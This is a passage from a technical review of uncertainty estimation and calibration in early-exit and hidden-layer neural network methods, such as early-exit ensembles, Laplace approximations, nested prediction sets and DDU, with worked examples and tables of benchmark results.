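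### Temperatures that change with depth

A further problem with language models is that their exits can be overconfident to different degrees at different depths. Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, trained output heads for the hidden layers of frozen language models and found that shallow layers often gave a high probability to a wrong token. In the MSDNets of Mofakhami and colleagues, the deeper exits were more overconfident. One difference is that the MSDNet exits were trained together with the network, so a correction that suits one kind of exit may be wrong for the other.

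Wen and Feng use a higher temperature in shallow layers:

$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\alpha$ is 0.2. In a 32-layer model, the temperature is 1.14 at layer 10 and 1 at the last layer. The model stops if the most probable token then has a probability of at least 0.55.

Such a small temperature can have a large effect if the rest of the probability is spread over many tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60 at layer 10. If one other token has the remaining 0.40, the temperature lowers the 0.60 to 0.59, and the model stops. If 1,000 tokens share the 0.40 equally, the temperature lowers the 0.60 to 0.38, and the model continues. The temperature therefore changes which tokens exit early, much as it reordered images A and B.

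In this design, the model drafts up to eight tokens with at most ten layers each, then runs the remaining layers on all of them at once. It keeps the drafts that agree with the full model and discards the rest. The text is therefore exactly what the full model would have written, and poor confidence estimates only slow generation.

Rejected drafts can still slow generation considerably. According to Wen and Feng's formula, which counts only accepted drafts, a 32-layer model that writes eight drafts per round would run at 2.0 times normal speed if 95% of drafts were acceptable, and at 1.6 times if 90% were. At 70%, roughly the rate that Kaplan measured halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, it would run at 0.7 times normal speed.

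On a mixed set of tasks, the method made four models 1.93 to 2.33 times as fast. Removing the layer-dependent temperature slowed the models, but removing the ten-layer limit on drafts slowed them more. Wen and Feng studied the settings on the same benchmark they used for their main results, so speeds on other text may be somewhat lower. They also judged $\alpha$ by speed, not by how well confidence matched accuracy, although the paper's subtitle calls the method "layer-wise confidence calibration".

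## Uncertainty from several exits taken together

When an input reaches a network's third exit, the network has already made two predictions about it. Some researchers treat the predictions from the different exits as an ensemble, combining them and taking disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they averaged a language model's layers for each language.

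### Why ensembles help, and how exits differ

An ordinary deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to make different mistakes elsewhere, so averaging cancels some errors and lowers confidence where the networks disagree. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, call deep ensembles simple, reliable and effective, but note that critics object to the computation needed to run several networks.

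Averaging helps less when the members make the same mistakes. Suppose $M$ predictors have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M} \right).$$

Averaging three independent predictors cuts the variance to a third of a single predictor's. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls to 87%. The exits of one network probably have strongly correlated errors, because each exit computes its features from those of the exit before.

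Early exits are also weaker than later ones, which can help or hurt. In the table, both photographs show a dog. The final output wrongly calls A a cat and correctly calls B a dog. (The rest of the probability is on "horse".)

| Prediction | A: cat | A: dog | B: cat | B: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Exit 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Final output | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
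| Equal average | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average weighted 1 : 2 : 3 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Averaging the exits equally lowers the confidence in the wrong answer on photograph A from 0.90 to 0.53, but on photograph B the weak exits turn a right answer into a wrong one. Giving later exits more weight keeps the right answer on B, but leaves more confidence in the wrong answer on A.

Disagreement between exits is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, although *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review of work on signals such as heartbeats, treats it as one, as in an ordinary ensemble. Exits may disagree about a clear photograph of an animal in an unusual pose only because the early layers can't classify it. They may also all agree that a mouse is a cat, even though the network was not trained on any images of mice.

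### Early-exit ensembles

Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, added exits to three standard networks and tested the combined exits on three medical image datasets. They compared them with deep ensembles and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and averages the results. The combined exits gave better-calibrated uncertainty than both methods and needed only one run of the network. The uncertainty measures improved by up to a factor of two, depending on the dataset and the comparison, and accuracy rose by up to 2% over a single network.

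*Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles* (Campbell, Qendro and colleagues, 2022) applied early exit ensembles to recordings of the heart and brain. In the best cases, they were about five times as fast as ensembles with five members, used about a fifth of the memory, and were 3.8 points more accurate than a single network. The typical improvement may be much smaller.

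A related paper on brain recordings, *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (2021), averages the softmax probabilities of all exits with equal weights and uses the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. This entropy is high when the exits' predictions conflict, but also when each exit spreads its probability across the classes, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

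Surprisingly, exits with shared layers were better calibrated than separate networks. This may be because early exits are unsure about most inputs, so including them in the average lowers confidence everywhere. In an overconfident network, this would improve the ECE much as a temperature above 1 does, even if the disagreement between exits carried no information. Testing whether the disagreement is informative requires comparing averaging with temperature scaling.

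*QUTE* (2024) varied the number of exits in a small image network from two to ten. Accuracy did not always improve with more exits, and the NLL rose slightly with ten because the exits' training losses had begun to disrupt the shared layers.

### A Laplace approximation at every exit

Meronen and colleagues made the comparison with temperature scaling while testing a more elaborate method on MSDNets. Their method averages predictions over the exits and over many plausible settings of each exit's weights.

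Training produces a single set of weights, but slightly different weights would fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of all possible weights, in proportion to how probable the training data make them. This is impractical to compute exactly for a neural network. The Laplace approximation replaces the true distribution of the weights with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the trained weights:

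$$\theta \sim N(\theta_{\text{trained}}, H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards around the trained weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight closely, and the Gaussian is narrow. If the loss is nearly flat, the Gaussian is wide. For a single weight, a curvature of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

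Meronen and colleagues applied this only to the last layer of each exit and kept all other weights fixed. The raw scores for an input with features $\phi$ then also follow a Gaussian:

$$z \sim N\bigl(W^\top \phi, \; (\phi^\top V \phi)\, U\bigr).$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ come from the curvature. The number $\phi^\top V \phi$ is large when the features point in a direction that was rare in training. The method draws 50 sets of scores, applies softmax to each and averages the results.

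Averaging over uncertain scores lowers confidence. If "cat" leads "dog" by exactly 3 points, its probability is 0.95. If the lead is equally likely to be 0 or 6, the average probability is only 0.75. But the method can detect a mouse only if its features look unusual, because a mouse with the features of a typical cat gets the same spread of scores as a cat.

They average the exits' predictions, weighting each by the computation the network has done to reach that exit. In their smallest CIFAR-100 network, the four exits come after 6.9, 14.4, 26.1 and 38.0 million operations, so their weights in the average at the last exit are 8%, 17%, 31% and 45%. The average at any exit uses only that exit and earlier ones, so the network can still stop early.

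### What each part contributes

The table shows results for the largest of the three network sizes, averaged over a range of computing budgets. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, NLL and ECE. The Laplace rows include a fitted temperature for each exit.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSDNet | 75.4 / 1.475 / 0.178 | 74.3 / 1.066 / 0.050 | 64.9 / 1.90 / 0.16 |
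| Temperature | 75.3 / 0.984 / 0.059 | 74.3 / 1.066 / 0.050 | 64.8 / 1.64 / 0.03 |
| Laplace | 75.3 / 0.996 / 0.075 | 74.3 / 1.053 / 0.020 | 64.7 / 1.65 / 0.04 |
| Averaged exits | 76.3 / 0.949 / 0.061 | 74.8 / 1.029 / 0.028 | 65.9 / 1.62 / 0.06 |
| Averaged exits, temperature | 76.2 / 0.886 / 0.032 | 74.9 / 1.029 / 0.022 | 65.9 / 1.54 / 0.04 |
| Averaged exits, Laplace | 76.3 / 0.885 / 0.025 | 74.8 / 1.032 / 0.032 | 65.6 / 1.58 / 0.09 |

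On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone removed two-thirds of the calibration error and gave over four-fifths of the full method's improvement in NLL. Averaging the exits also raised accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do, by about one point on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 and half a point on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, averaging and temperature scaling together gave a lower NLL than either alone. The earlier exits therefore hold information that the last one lacks.

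The Laplace approximation added little to this. It barely changed the NLL on CIFAR-100 and made both the NLL and the ECE worse on Caltech-256. On ImageNet, it seems much better than a temperature when the exits aren't averaged, but the temperature was tuned only coarsely. Meronen and colleagues tried ten values, including 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 but not, for example, 1.1. The best was 1.0, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

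Averaging can also harm calibration. In the smallest ImageNet network, it raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.055 and the accuracy by only 0.1 points. That network was already well calibrated, and the weak exits probably made it underconfident.

Accuracy at a given budget can improve through better answers or better decisions about when to stop. To separate the two, Meronen and colleagues let the full method decide where each image should stop but returned the plain network's answer at that exit. With the large network on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% when the full method also gave the answers. Better stopping thus explains about a third of the gain, though they warn that mixing two sets of predictions can make good stopping decisions look bad. They also tried the variance of the predictions, which directly measures disagreement between the draws, as the stopping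 score, but it worked less well than ordinary confidence.

### Learning how much each layer should count

Weights based on computation are only a guess at how useful each exit is. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, fit the weights to data instead. They freeze a network, train a linear probe on each of its blocks using the original training images, and add up the raw scores:

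$$p = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k z_k\Bigr), \qquad \beta_k \ge 0,$$

where $z_1$ to $z_{d-1}$ are the probes' scores and $z_d$ are the network's own. They choose the $\beta_k$ on held-out images by minimising the NLL. If every weight except $\beta_d$ is zero, the method is ordinary temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta_d$. With enough held-out data, it should therefore do at least about as well as temperature scaling on the loss it minimises.

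An undecided exit lowers the top class's probability when the exits' probabilities are averaged, but has no effect when their scores are added. Suppose the final output scores "cat" 3 points above "dog", and an early probe scores them equally. Averaging their probabilities gives "cat" 0.73. Adding their scores keeps the lead at 3, so the probability stays at the final output's 0.95.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the method reached 74.5% accuracy, an ECE of 0.023 and an NLL of 1.04, compared with 73.8%, 0.060 and 1.16 for temperature scaling. The ECE for temperature scaling is rather high compared with the 0.016 that Hekler and colleagues got on ImageNet with a temperature, although they used a different network. The method's advantage over temperature scaling grew as Khalifa and colleagues corrupted the test images more severely.

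For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 that already used Monte Carlo dropout, the best setting lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.016. But it also raised the NLL from 0.709 to 0.716 and cut accuracy by 0.4 points, so the probabilities were no better overall.

### A Gaussian process on every layer

Disagreement between exits is an indirect sign that an input is unfamiliar. A long distance from the training examples is a more direct sign. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2023) measures this distance in every hidden layer. Its method, the deep Vecchia ensemble, predicts numbers, not classes.

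A Gaussian process predicts a number by comparing a new input with the training examples. It returns a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger when the nearest examples are far away. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Vecchia's approximation uses only the nearest examples, for instance 200. Jimenez and Katzfuss fit one such process to the features of each layer, so the neighbours can differ between layers.

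If layer $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the combined prediction is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\beta_k \, \mu_k}{\sigma_k^2},$$

with weights $\beta_k$ that add up to one. Suppose one layer predicts 10 with a variance of 1, another predicts 20 with a variance of 9, and both have a weight of 0.5. The combined mean is 11 and the variance is 1.8, because the more certain layer counts for more.

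This also protects against feature collapse. If a layer gives two inputs the same features but their correct values differ, its Gaussian process treats the difference as noise, so its variance rises and it has less influence on the ensemble. In a test on artificial data where the network's final layer merged distinct inputs, the ensemble had a mean squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the network.

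However, disagreement between the layers doesn't raise the combined variance. In the example, the variance would still be 1.8 if both layers predicted 10. The method gives high uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, but not for inputs on which the layers make confident but conflicting predictions.

On benchmark tasks, the ensemble's average error was lower than the network's on some datasets and about the same on others. The gains were larger for Chemformer, a network trained on 100 million molecules. Its typical error in predicting how well a substance dissolves in water fell from 0.57 to 0.35. The method needs the network's training data at prediction time, and it assumes that the noise in the target follows a bell curve, so it doesn't apply directly to classification.

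Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the idea to classifiers. They leave the predicted class alone and correct only its confidence. For each example, they record the residual

$$r = c - s,$$

where $s$ is the confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A Gaussian process learns to predict the residual from the features of the layers and the confidence. If the network gave similar examples a confidence of 0.9 and got 60% of them right, their average residual is −0.3, and the corrected confidence is about 0.6.

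The process compares two examples using one similarity measure that applies across all layers, and adds a second when the features come from the same layer. Lee and Kim argue for modelling each layer because overconfidence builds up through the network, while earlier methods treated the network as a single block.

The formula does not guarantee that the corrected confidence stays between 0 and 1. The table of similarities also grows quickly with the number of examples and layers. With 5,000 examples and 16 layers, it has 80,000 rows and columns, or 6.4 billion entries. Lee and Kim simplify the similarity measure partly for this reason.

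### Sets of labels that only shrink

An exit can also return a set of plausible labels, for example "cat or dog". This prediction set is constructed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. Conformal prediction, a common way to build such sets, uses labelled held-out examples to decide how many labels to include.

Prediction sets built separately at each exit can contradict each other. Exit 2 might return "cat or dog", exit 3 "cat" and exit 4 "dog or horse". Someone who acted on exit 3 would have ruled out the dog too early. Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2024), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, therefore want sets that can only shrink from one exit to the next.

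Keeping only the labels that appear in every prediction set so far makes errors accumulate, because a label dropped at one exit cannot return. If each of seven exits misses the true label 5% of the time, and the misses are independent, the true label is lost about 30% of the time.

Jazbec and colleagues solve this with a sequential test, a kind of test that stays valid however often one looks at the results. Each candidate label $y$ has a running score that starts at 1. At every exit, the method multiplies the score by a ratio:

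$$R_t(y) = \prod_{l=1}^{t} \frac{p_l(y \mid x, D)}{p(y \mid x, W_l)}.$$

A label's score is the product of one ratio from each exit so far. The numerator is the label's probability averaged over all plausible weights of exit $l$, given the training data $D$, and the denominator is its probability under one random draw of the weights, $W_l$. The method removes a label once its score exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 95% set. If the ratio for "horse" is 3 at each exit, its score goes from 3 to 9 to 27, and the method removes "horse" at the third exit.

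The guarantee depends on the true label's score staying at 1 on average. It does so if one draws the weights from the distribution $p(W \mid D^*)$, where $D^*$ is the training data plus the new input with its true label $y^*$. By Bayes' rule, the average ratio is then

$$\int \frac{p(y^* \mid D)}{p(y^* \mid W)} \cdot \frac{p(y^* \mid W)\, p(W \mid D)}{p(y^* \mid D)} \, dW = \int p(W \mid D)\, dW = 1.$$

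The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and can't go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. Likewise, the true label has at most a 5% chance of ever being removed across all the exits, so keeping only the labels that survive every exit adds no further error.

No one can draw from $p(W \mid D^*)$, because this requires the true label. Jazbec and colleagues use the distribution based on the training data alone, which turns the exact guarantee into an approximate one. They prove that the chance of losing the true label is at most

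$$\alpha + \sqrt{1 - e^{-K}},$$

where $K$ adds up, over the exits, how much the new example would change the distribution of the weights. With a large training set and a familiar input, $K$ is small. But the bound is sensitive, and a $K$ of only 0.01 raises it from 5% to 15%.

For an unfamiliar input the approximation is poor, and usually every label ends up above the limit, which leaves the set empty. Jazbec and colleagues treat an empty set as a warning that the input is out-of-distribution. On artificial data, sets quickly became empty for inputs far from the training examples. But a set can be small for several exits before it becomes empty, which makes the prediction seem confident. For inputs in a gap between two groups of training examples, the intervals were narrower than for familiar inputs.

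On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the sets were perfectly nested and contained the true label at a high rate at all exits. Simply intersecting conformal sets broke their guarantee. The nested sets were up to about twice as large as the usual ones, and were largest at the early exits, which matter most to someone who wants to stop early. Drawing several sets of weights at each exit makes the prediction sets shrink faster, but they then exclude the true label more often.

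### Cost compared with one run of the network

| Method | Computation beyond one run | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Four more runs | Five trained networks |
| Early-exit ensemble | The exits' own layers | Training with exits |
| Averaged exits, given a network with exits | Up to 0.002% on CIFAR-100 | None |
| Laplace approximation, 50 draws | 0.04–0.4% | Curvature of the training loss |
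| Layer-stack temperature scaling | Under 0.7% | Probes and held-out images |
| Deep Vecchia ensemble | A search for neighbours in each layer | Stored features of the training data |
| Nested prediction sets | One ratio per label and exit | A Bayesian or similar model at each exit |

The Laplace approximation adds so few operations only because Meronen and colleagues did most of the calculation in advance. With 1,000 classes and 500 features, the direct method takes about 436 million extra operations per exit, and theirs takes about 0.6 million. Their smallest ImageNet network needs 340 million operations to reach its first exit, so the direct method could cancel the savings from stopping there.

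Storage can matter more than speed. For 50,000 training images and 16 layers with 512 features each, a deep Vecchia ensemble must store 410 million numbers, about 16 times the number of weights in a ResNet-50. On very small devices, even ordinary exits take up too much memory. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2025) instead adds small output blocks at the end of the network and trains them to reproduce what the early exits learned. On larger models, it reports performance comparable to the closest earlier method with models 59% smaller. It also reports 31% less delay on a microcontroller.

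Using separate networks also doesn't have to take five full runs. Xia and Bouganis use cascades, which run another network only when the first one's prediction isn't good enough. If a fifth of the inputs need a second network of the same size, the average is 1.2 runs per input. *SQUAD* combines the two approaches by basing its prediction on a quorum of early-exit networks.

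## Whether hidden features can replace a purpose-built uncertainty module

Combining the exits of a network doesn't reliably expose unfamiliar inputs such as the mouse. Other methods try to detect these inputs in a single run of the network by measuring how close an input's features are to those of the training examples. Most of these methods also change how the network is trained or replace its last layer. A purpose-built uncertainty module is a component or training change of this kind, added so that the network can estimate its uncertainty. Jimenez and Katzfuss argue that the special training is unnecessary because an ordinary network already contains a layer that works well enough.

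### Familiarity as distance or density

Three of these methods serve as the usual points of comparison. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and treats an input as uncertain if its features lie far from the nearest centre. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the distance to the training examples. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept the ordinary softmax layer and added a density model after training. Their method, DDU, fits one bell curve per class to the features $h$ of the training examples:

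$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c \, N(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of their features. Fitting takes a single pass through the training set. A low density $q(h)$ marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, DDU trusts the softmax probabilities, which engineers can still correct with a temperature.

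A one-feature example shows why DDU keeps both numbers. Suppose training cats lie around +1 and training dogs around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Photograph | Feature | Probability of "cat" | Density, relative to a typical cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 1 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| Blurred animal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Mouse | 4 | Practically 1 | 0.00000002 |

The softmax probability detects the blurred animal but not the mouse, which lies far from the boundary on the cat side. The density detects the mouse, but it is fairly high for the blurred animal. DUQ uses a single number for both cases, and Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous input between two class centres can seem far from both. DUQ may therefore confuse the blurred animal with the mouse.

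### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

All three methods fail if feature collapse gives the mouse a feature of 1, the same as a typical cat, because no calculation on that layer's features can then distinguish the two. A classifier can easily learn to collapse features this way, because separating cats from dogs doesn't require the details that separate cats from mice.

To rule it out, the features $h(x)$ must satisfy a two-sided condition, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz:

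$$L_1 \, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2 \, d(x_1, x_2), \qquad L_1 > 0,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. The left side requires sensitivity, meaning that different inputs keep different features. The right side requires smoothness, so that a small change in the input can't move the features far, which helps the network on new examples.

The usefulness of the condition depends on the distance $d$, which would ideally be large between a cat and a mouse and small between two photographs of the same cat. The practical methods use ordinary distance between pixel values, and moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many of those values. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) consider such distances not meaningful for images. They found that enforcing the condition more strongly did not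 reliably improve uncertainty estimates.

### Why spectral normalisation needs retraining and residual connections

SNGP and DDU try to meet the condition with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number of a two-number vector and halves the second has a spectral norm of 2. If the limit is 1, the method divides all the weights by 2, so the first number stays the same and the second shrinks to a quarter of its original value.

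The example shows that a limit on stretching does not prevent shrinking. In a plain layer, nothing stops the weights from shrinking a difference between two inputs to zero. A residual layer avoids this because it adds its input to its output, giving $x + g(x)$. If $g$ can stretch differences by a factor of at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \;\le\; \bigl\|\bigl(x_1 + g(x_1)\bigr) - \bigl(x_2 + g(x_2)\bigr)\bigr\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

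With $c = 0.5$, inputs that are 1 apart stay at least 0.5 apart, because the update can cancel at most half the difference. SNGP and DDU therefore need networks with residual connections, such as ResNets, and the standard theory doesn't cover VGG-16, which has none.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. After 20 such layers, the guaranteed minimum distance is 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Mukhoti and colleagues, and Jimenez and Katzfuss, also set the limit on each update at 3 instead of below 1. An update with a limit of 3 can cancel its input, so spectral normalisation at this setting has to be justified by experiment.

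The limit also can't be added to a finished network. Rescaling the weights afterwards would change the network's answers, because each layer has adapted to the scale of the layers before it. Engineers must therefore retrain the network from the start, applying the limit throughout. DUQ instead uses a penalty on how strongly the features respond to changes in the input. This is slower, because training has to differentiate the network's gradients a second time. DUQ also failed to converge on CIFAR-100 in separate experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues and by Postels and colleagues.

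### How much the special training adds

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score separated CIFAR-10 images from images in two datasets not used in training. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
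| Density, ordinary network | 0.961 | 0.909 |
| Density, spectral normalisation (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble of five networks. But a density model on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network gave most of DDU's gain over softmax entropy at detecting CIFAR-100 images, and about half of it for SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that residual connections alone make the features sensitive enough for this. Spectral normalisation mattered more for a network trained on CIFAR-100. At detecting Tiny ImageNet images, that network's AUROC was 0.815 with softmax entropy, 0.781 with density alone, and 0.831 with density and spectral normalisation.

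VGG-16 did worse throughout. Its feature density scored 0.893 on SVHN without spectral normalisation and 0.896 with it, compared with 0.928 for an ensemble of VGG-16 networks. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that feature density is unreliable in a network with feature collapse.

### Finding a layer before the collapse

Jimenez and Katzfuss accept that the last hidden layer may have collapsed, so they look for an earlier layer that has not and attach a readout there, which they call a probabilistic skip connection. Their earlier deep Vecchia ensemble also estimated uncertainty from hidden layers, but it used every layer and handled only regression.

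They first measure how tightly each layer groups the training examples of a class:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_T)}.$$

NC1 is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_T$ is their covariance around the overall mean, and Tr adds up the variances of the individual features. It is 0 if every example sits on its class mean and 1 if the classes all have the same mean. Suppose a layer has one feature, with two cats at 0 and 2 and two dogs at 4 and 6. The variance around the class means is 1 and the variance around the overall mean is 5, so NC1 is 0.2. If a later layer moves the cats to 0.5 and 1.5 and the dogs to 4.5 and 5.5, NC1 falls to 0.06.

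Jimenez and Katzfuss treat a layer as collapsed if its NC1 is below 0.2. They then measure NC4, the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule on validation images. Their candidate is the layer with the highest NC4 among those that have not collapsed. If a layer is very close to the cutoff, they combine the layers on both sides of it.

They tested the idea behind this rule on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. With spectral normalisation, NC1 stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the collapse came earlier, but several layers before the collapse already matched the final layer's nearest-mean accuracy. Those layers lie near the start of what Masarczyk and colleagues would call the tunnel. Spectral normalisation also lowered nearest-mean accuracy in all but the last two layers, in effect spreading classification over more of the network.

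A small artificial example showed the same pattern. The inputs were pairs of numbers, and the label depended only on the sign of the first. Jimenez and Katzfuss changed the second number of an input and followed the original and changed points through the network. With a strict limit on stretching, the points were still apart in the last hidden layer. With a looser limit, they had merged in that layer but were still apart in an earlier one.

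### From the chosen layer to a prediction

A convolutional layer has too many features for a density model. The candidate layer in the ResNet-50 had 131,072, so a full covariance matrix would have had about 17 billion entries. The Gaussian density formula also needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when a class has fewer examples than features.

Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore shrink the layer with a Tucker decomposition, a version of principal component analysis for tables with more than two dimensions. It finds a few weighted combinations of channels, and a few of image positions, that preserve most of the variation. A layer with 512 channels and 256 positions might shrink to 16 combinations of channels and 8 of positions, or 128 features. To keep the calculation manageable, they ignore correlations between channels. They recommend the smallest sizes that leave NC1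 and NC4 nearly unchanged, though in the ResNet-50 the projection raised NC1 from 0.28 to 0.50, while nearest-mean accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.94.

On the reduced features they fit two models. The first is DDU's density model, which flags unfamiliar inputs. The second is a new linear classifier with a Laplace approximation, which gives the prediction for familiar inputs. The complete predictor is

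$$f'(x) = g'\bigl(t(h_j(x))\bigr),$$

where $h_j$ is the network up to layer $j$, $t$ is the projection and $g'$ stands for the new models. The remaining layers of the original network play no part in the answer.

Neither NC1 nor NC4 establishes the two-sided condition, because both use only familiar examples. A layer may preserve plenty of variation among cats, such as their colour and the lighting, and still place an unfamiliar animal, such as a mouse, in the middle of them. The measurements can identify a plausible layer, but only a test with unfamiliar inputs can show whether it works.

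### What the skip connections achieved

On familiar images, Jimenez and Katzfuss compared three versions of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.00 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Ordinary, with skip connection | 95.80 | 0.136 | 0.005 |
| Retrained with spectral normalisation | 96.00 | 0.153 | 0.022 |

The skip connection cut the ECE by more than three-quarters and cost 0.2 points of accuracy, or 20 of the 10,000 test images.

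The test on unfamiliar inputs used networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that could pass for two different digits. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothes from FashionMNIST. The table gives the AUROC of the density for separating digits from clothes, and of the predictive entropy for separating ambiguous digits from clear ones.

| Network | Digits or clothes | Clear or ambiguous digits |
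|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, skip connection | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The VGG-16 result is the best evidence for the method. The density of the network's last hidden layer did not distinguish some clothes from digits, but the density of an earlier layer in the same frozen network separated them almost perfectly. VGG-16 could not be retrained with spectral normalisation because it has no residual connections. The ResNet-18 result is uninformative because the ordinary network already scored 0.99.

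Both networks got worse at recognising ambiguous digits. The skip connection raised the entropy of ambiguous digits, but also that of clear ones. The appendix describes this change as an improvement for VGG-16, which contradicts the paper's own table. An engineer could easily avoid the loss by taking only the density from the hidden layer and keeping the original softmax output for familiar inputs, as DDU does. For VGG-16, this would combine the table's 1.0 with its 0.98 and leave the network's answers unchanged, but it would require running all the layers.

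### The missing temperature

Jimenez and Katzfuss report no results for a temperature-scaled network, but Mukhoti and colleagues do. Jimenez and Katzfuss used the same training procedure and adapted the same code, and the two papers' ordinary networks perform almost identically, with accuracies of 96.00% and 95.98% and ECEs of 2.3% and 2.29%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Mukhoti and colleagues' network to 0.85%.

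Fitting a single number on held-out images therefore gives about four-fifths of the skip connection's improvement in ECE, with no loss of accuracy. The remaining gap, between 0.85% and 0.5%, is small enough to depend on how each group binned its predictions. The comparison covers only ECE because Mukhoti and colleagues don't give the corrected network's NLL.

Spectral normalisation is a weak baseline on this measure, as it left the uncorrected ECE practically unchanged, at 2.2%, in both papers. It is designed to preserve distances so that unfamiliar inputs can be detected, and there was little reason to expect it to give better-calibrated confidence on familiar ones.

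Even the part of the gain that a temperature can't explain may not come from the choice of layer. Adding the skip connection also involves reducing the number of features, training a new classifier and averaging over its weights. Jordahn and Olmos more than halved the ECE of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 by training new top layers on frozen features, without changing the depth. Fitting the same new classifier to the last hidden layer would show how much the earlier layer contributes. The earlier layer might help because Jimenez and Katzfuss fit the new classifier on training images, which is risky when those images cluster unnaturally tightly, and the rule that NC1 must exceed 0.2 excludes the layers where this is worst.

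The tests for unfamiliar inputs are also easy, because clothes look very unlike digits. Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test the skip connection on harder pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where a mouse in one set looks rather like a cat in the other. On that pair, Mukhoti and colleagues found that density improved on the AUROC of softmax entropy by only about 0.02. Jimenez and Katzfuss also did not test the skip connection on ImageNet, where DDU's density separated ordinary photographs from the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O with an AUROC of only 0.594 for a ResNet-50. Softmax entropy scored 0.507, no better than guessing.

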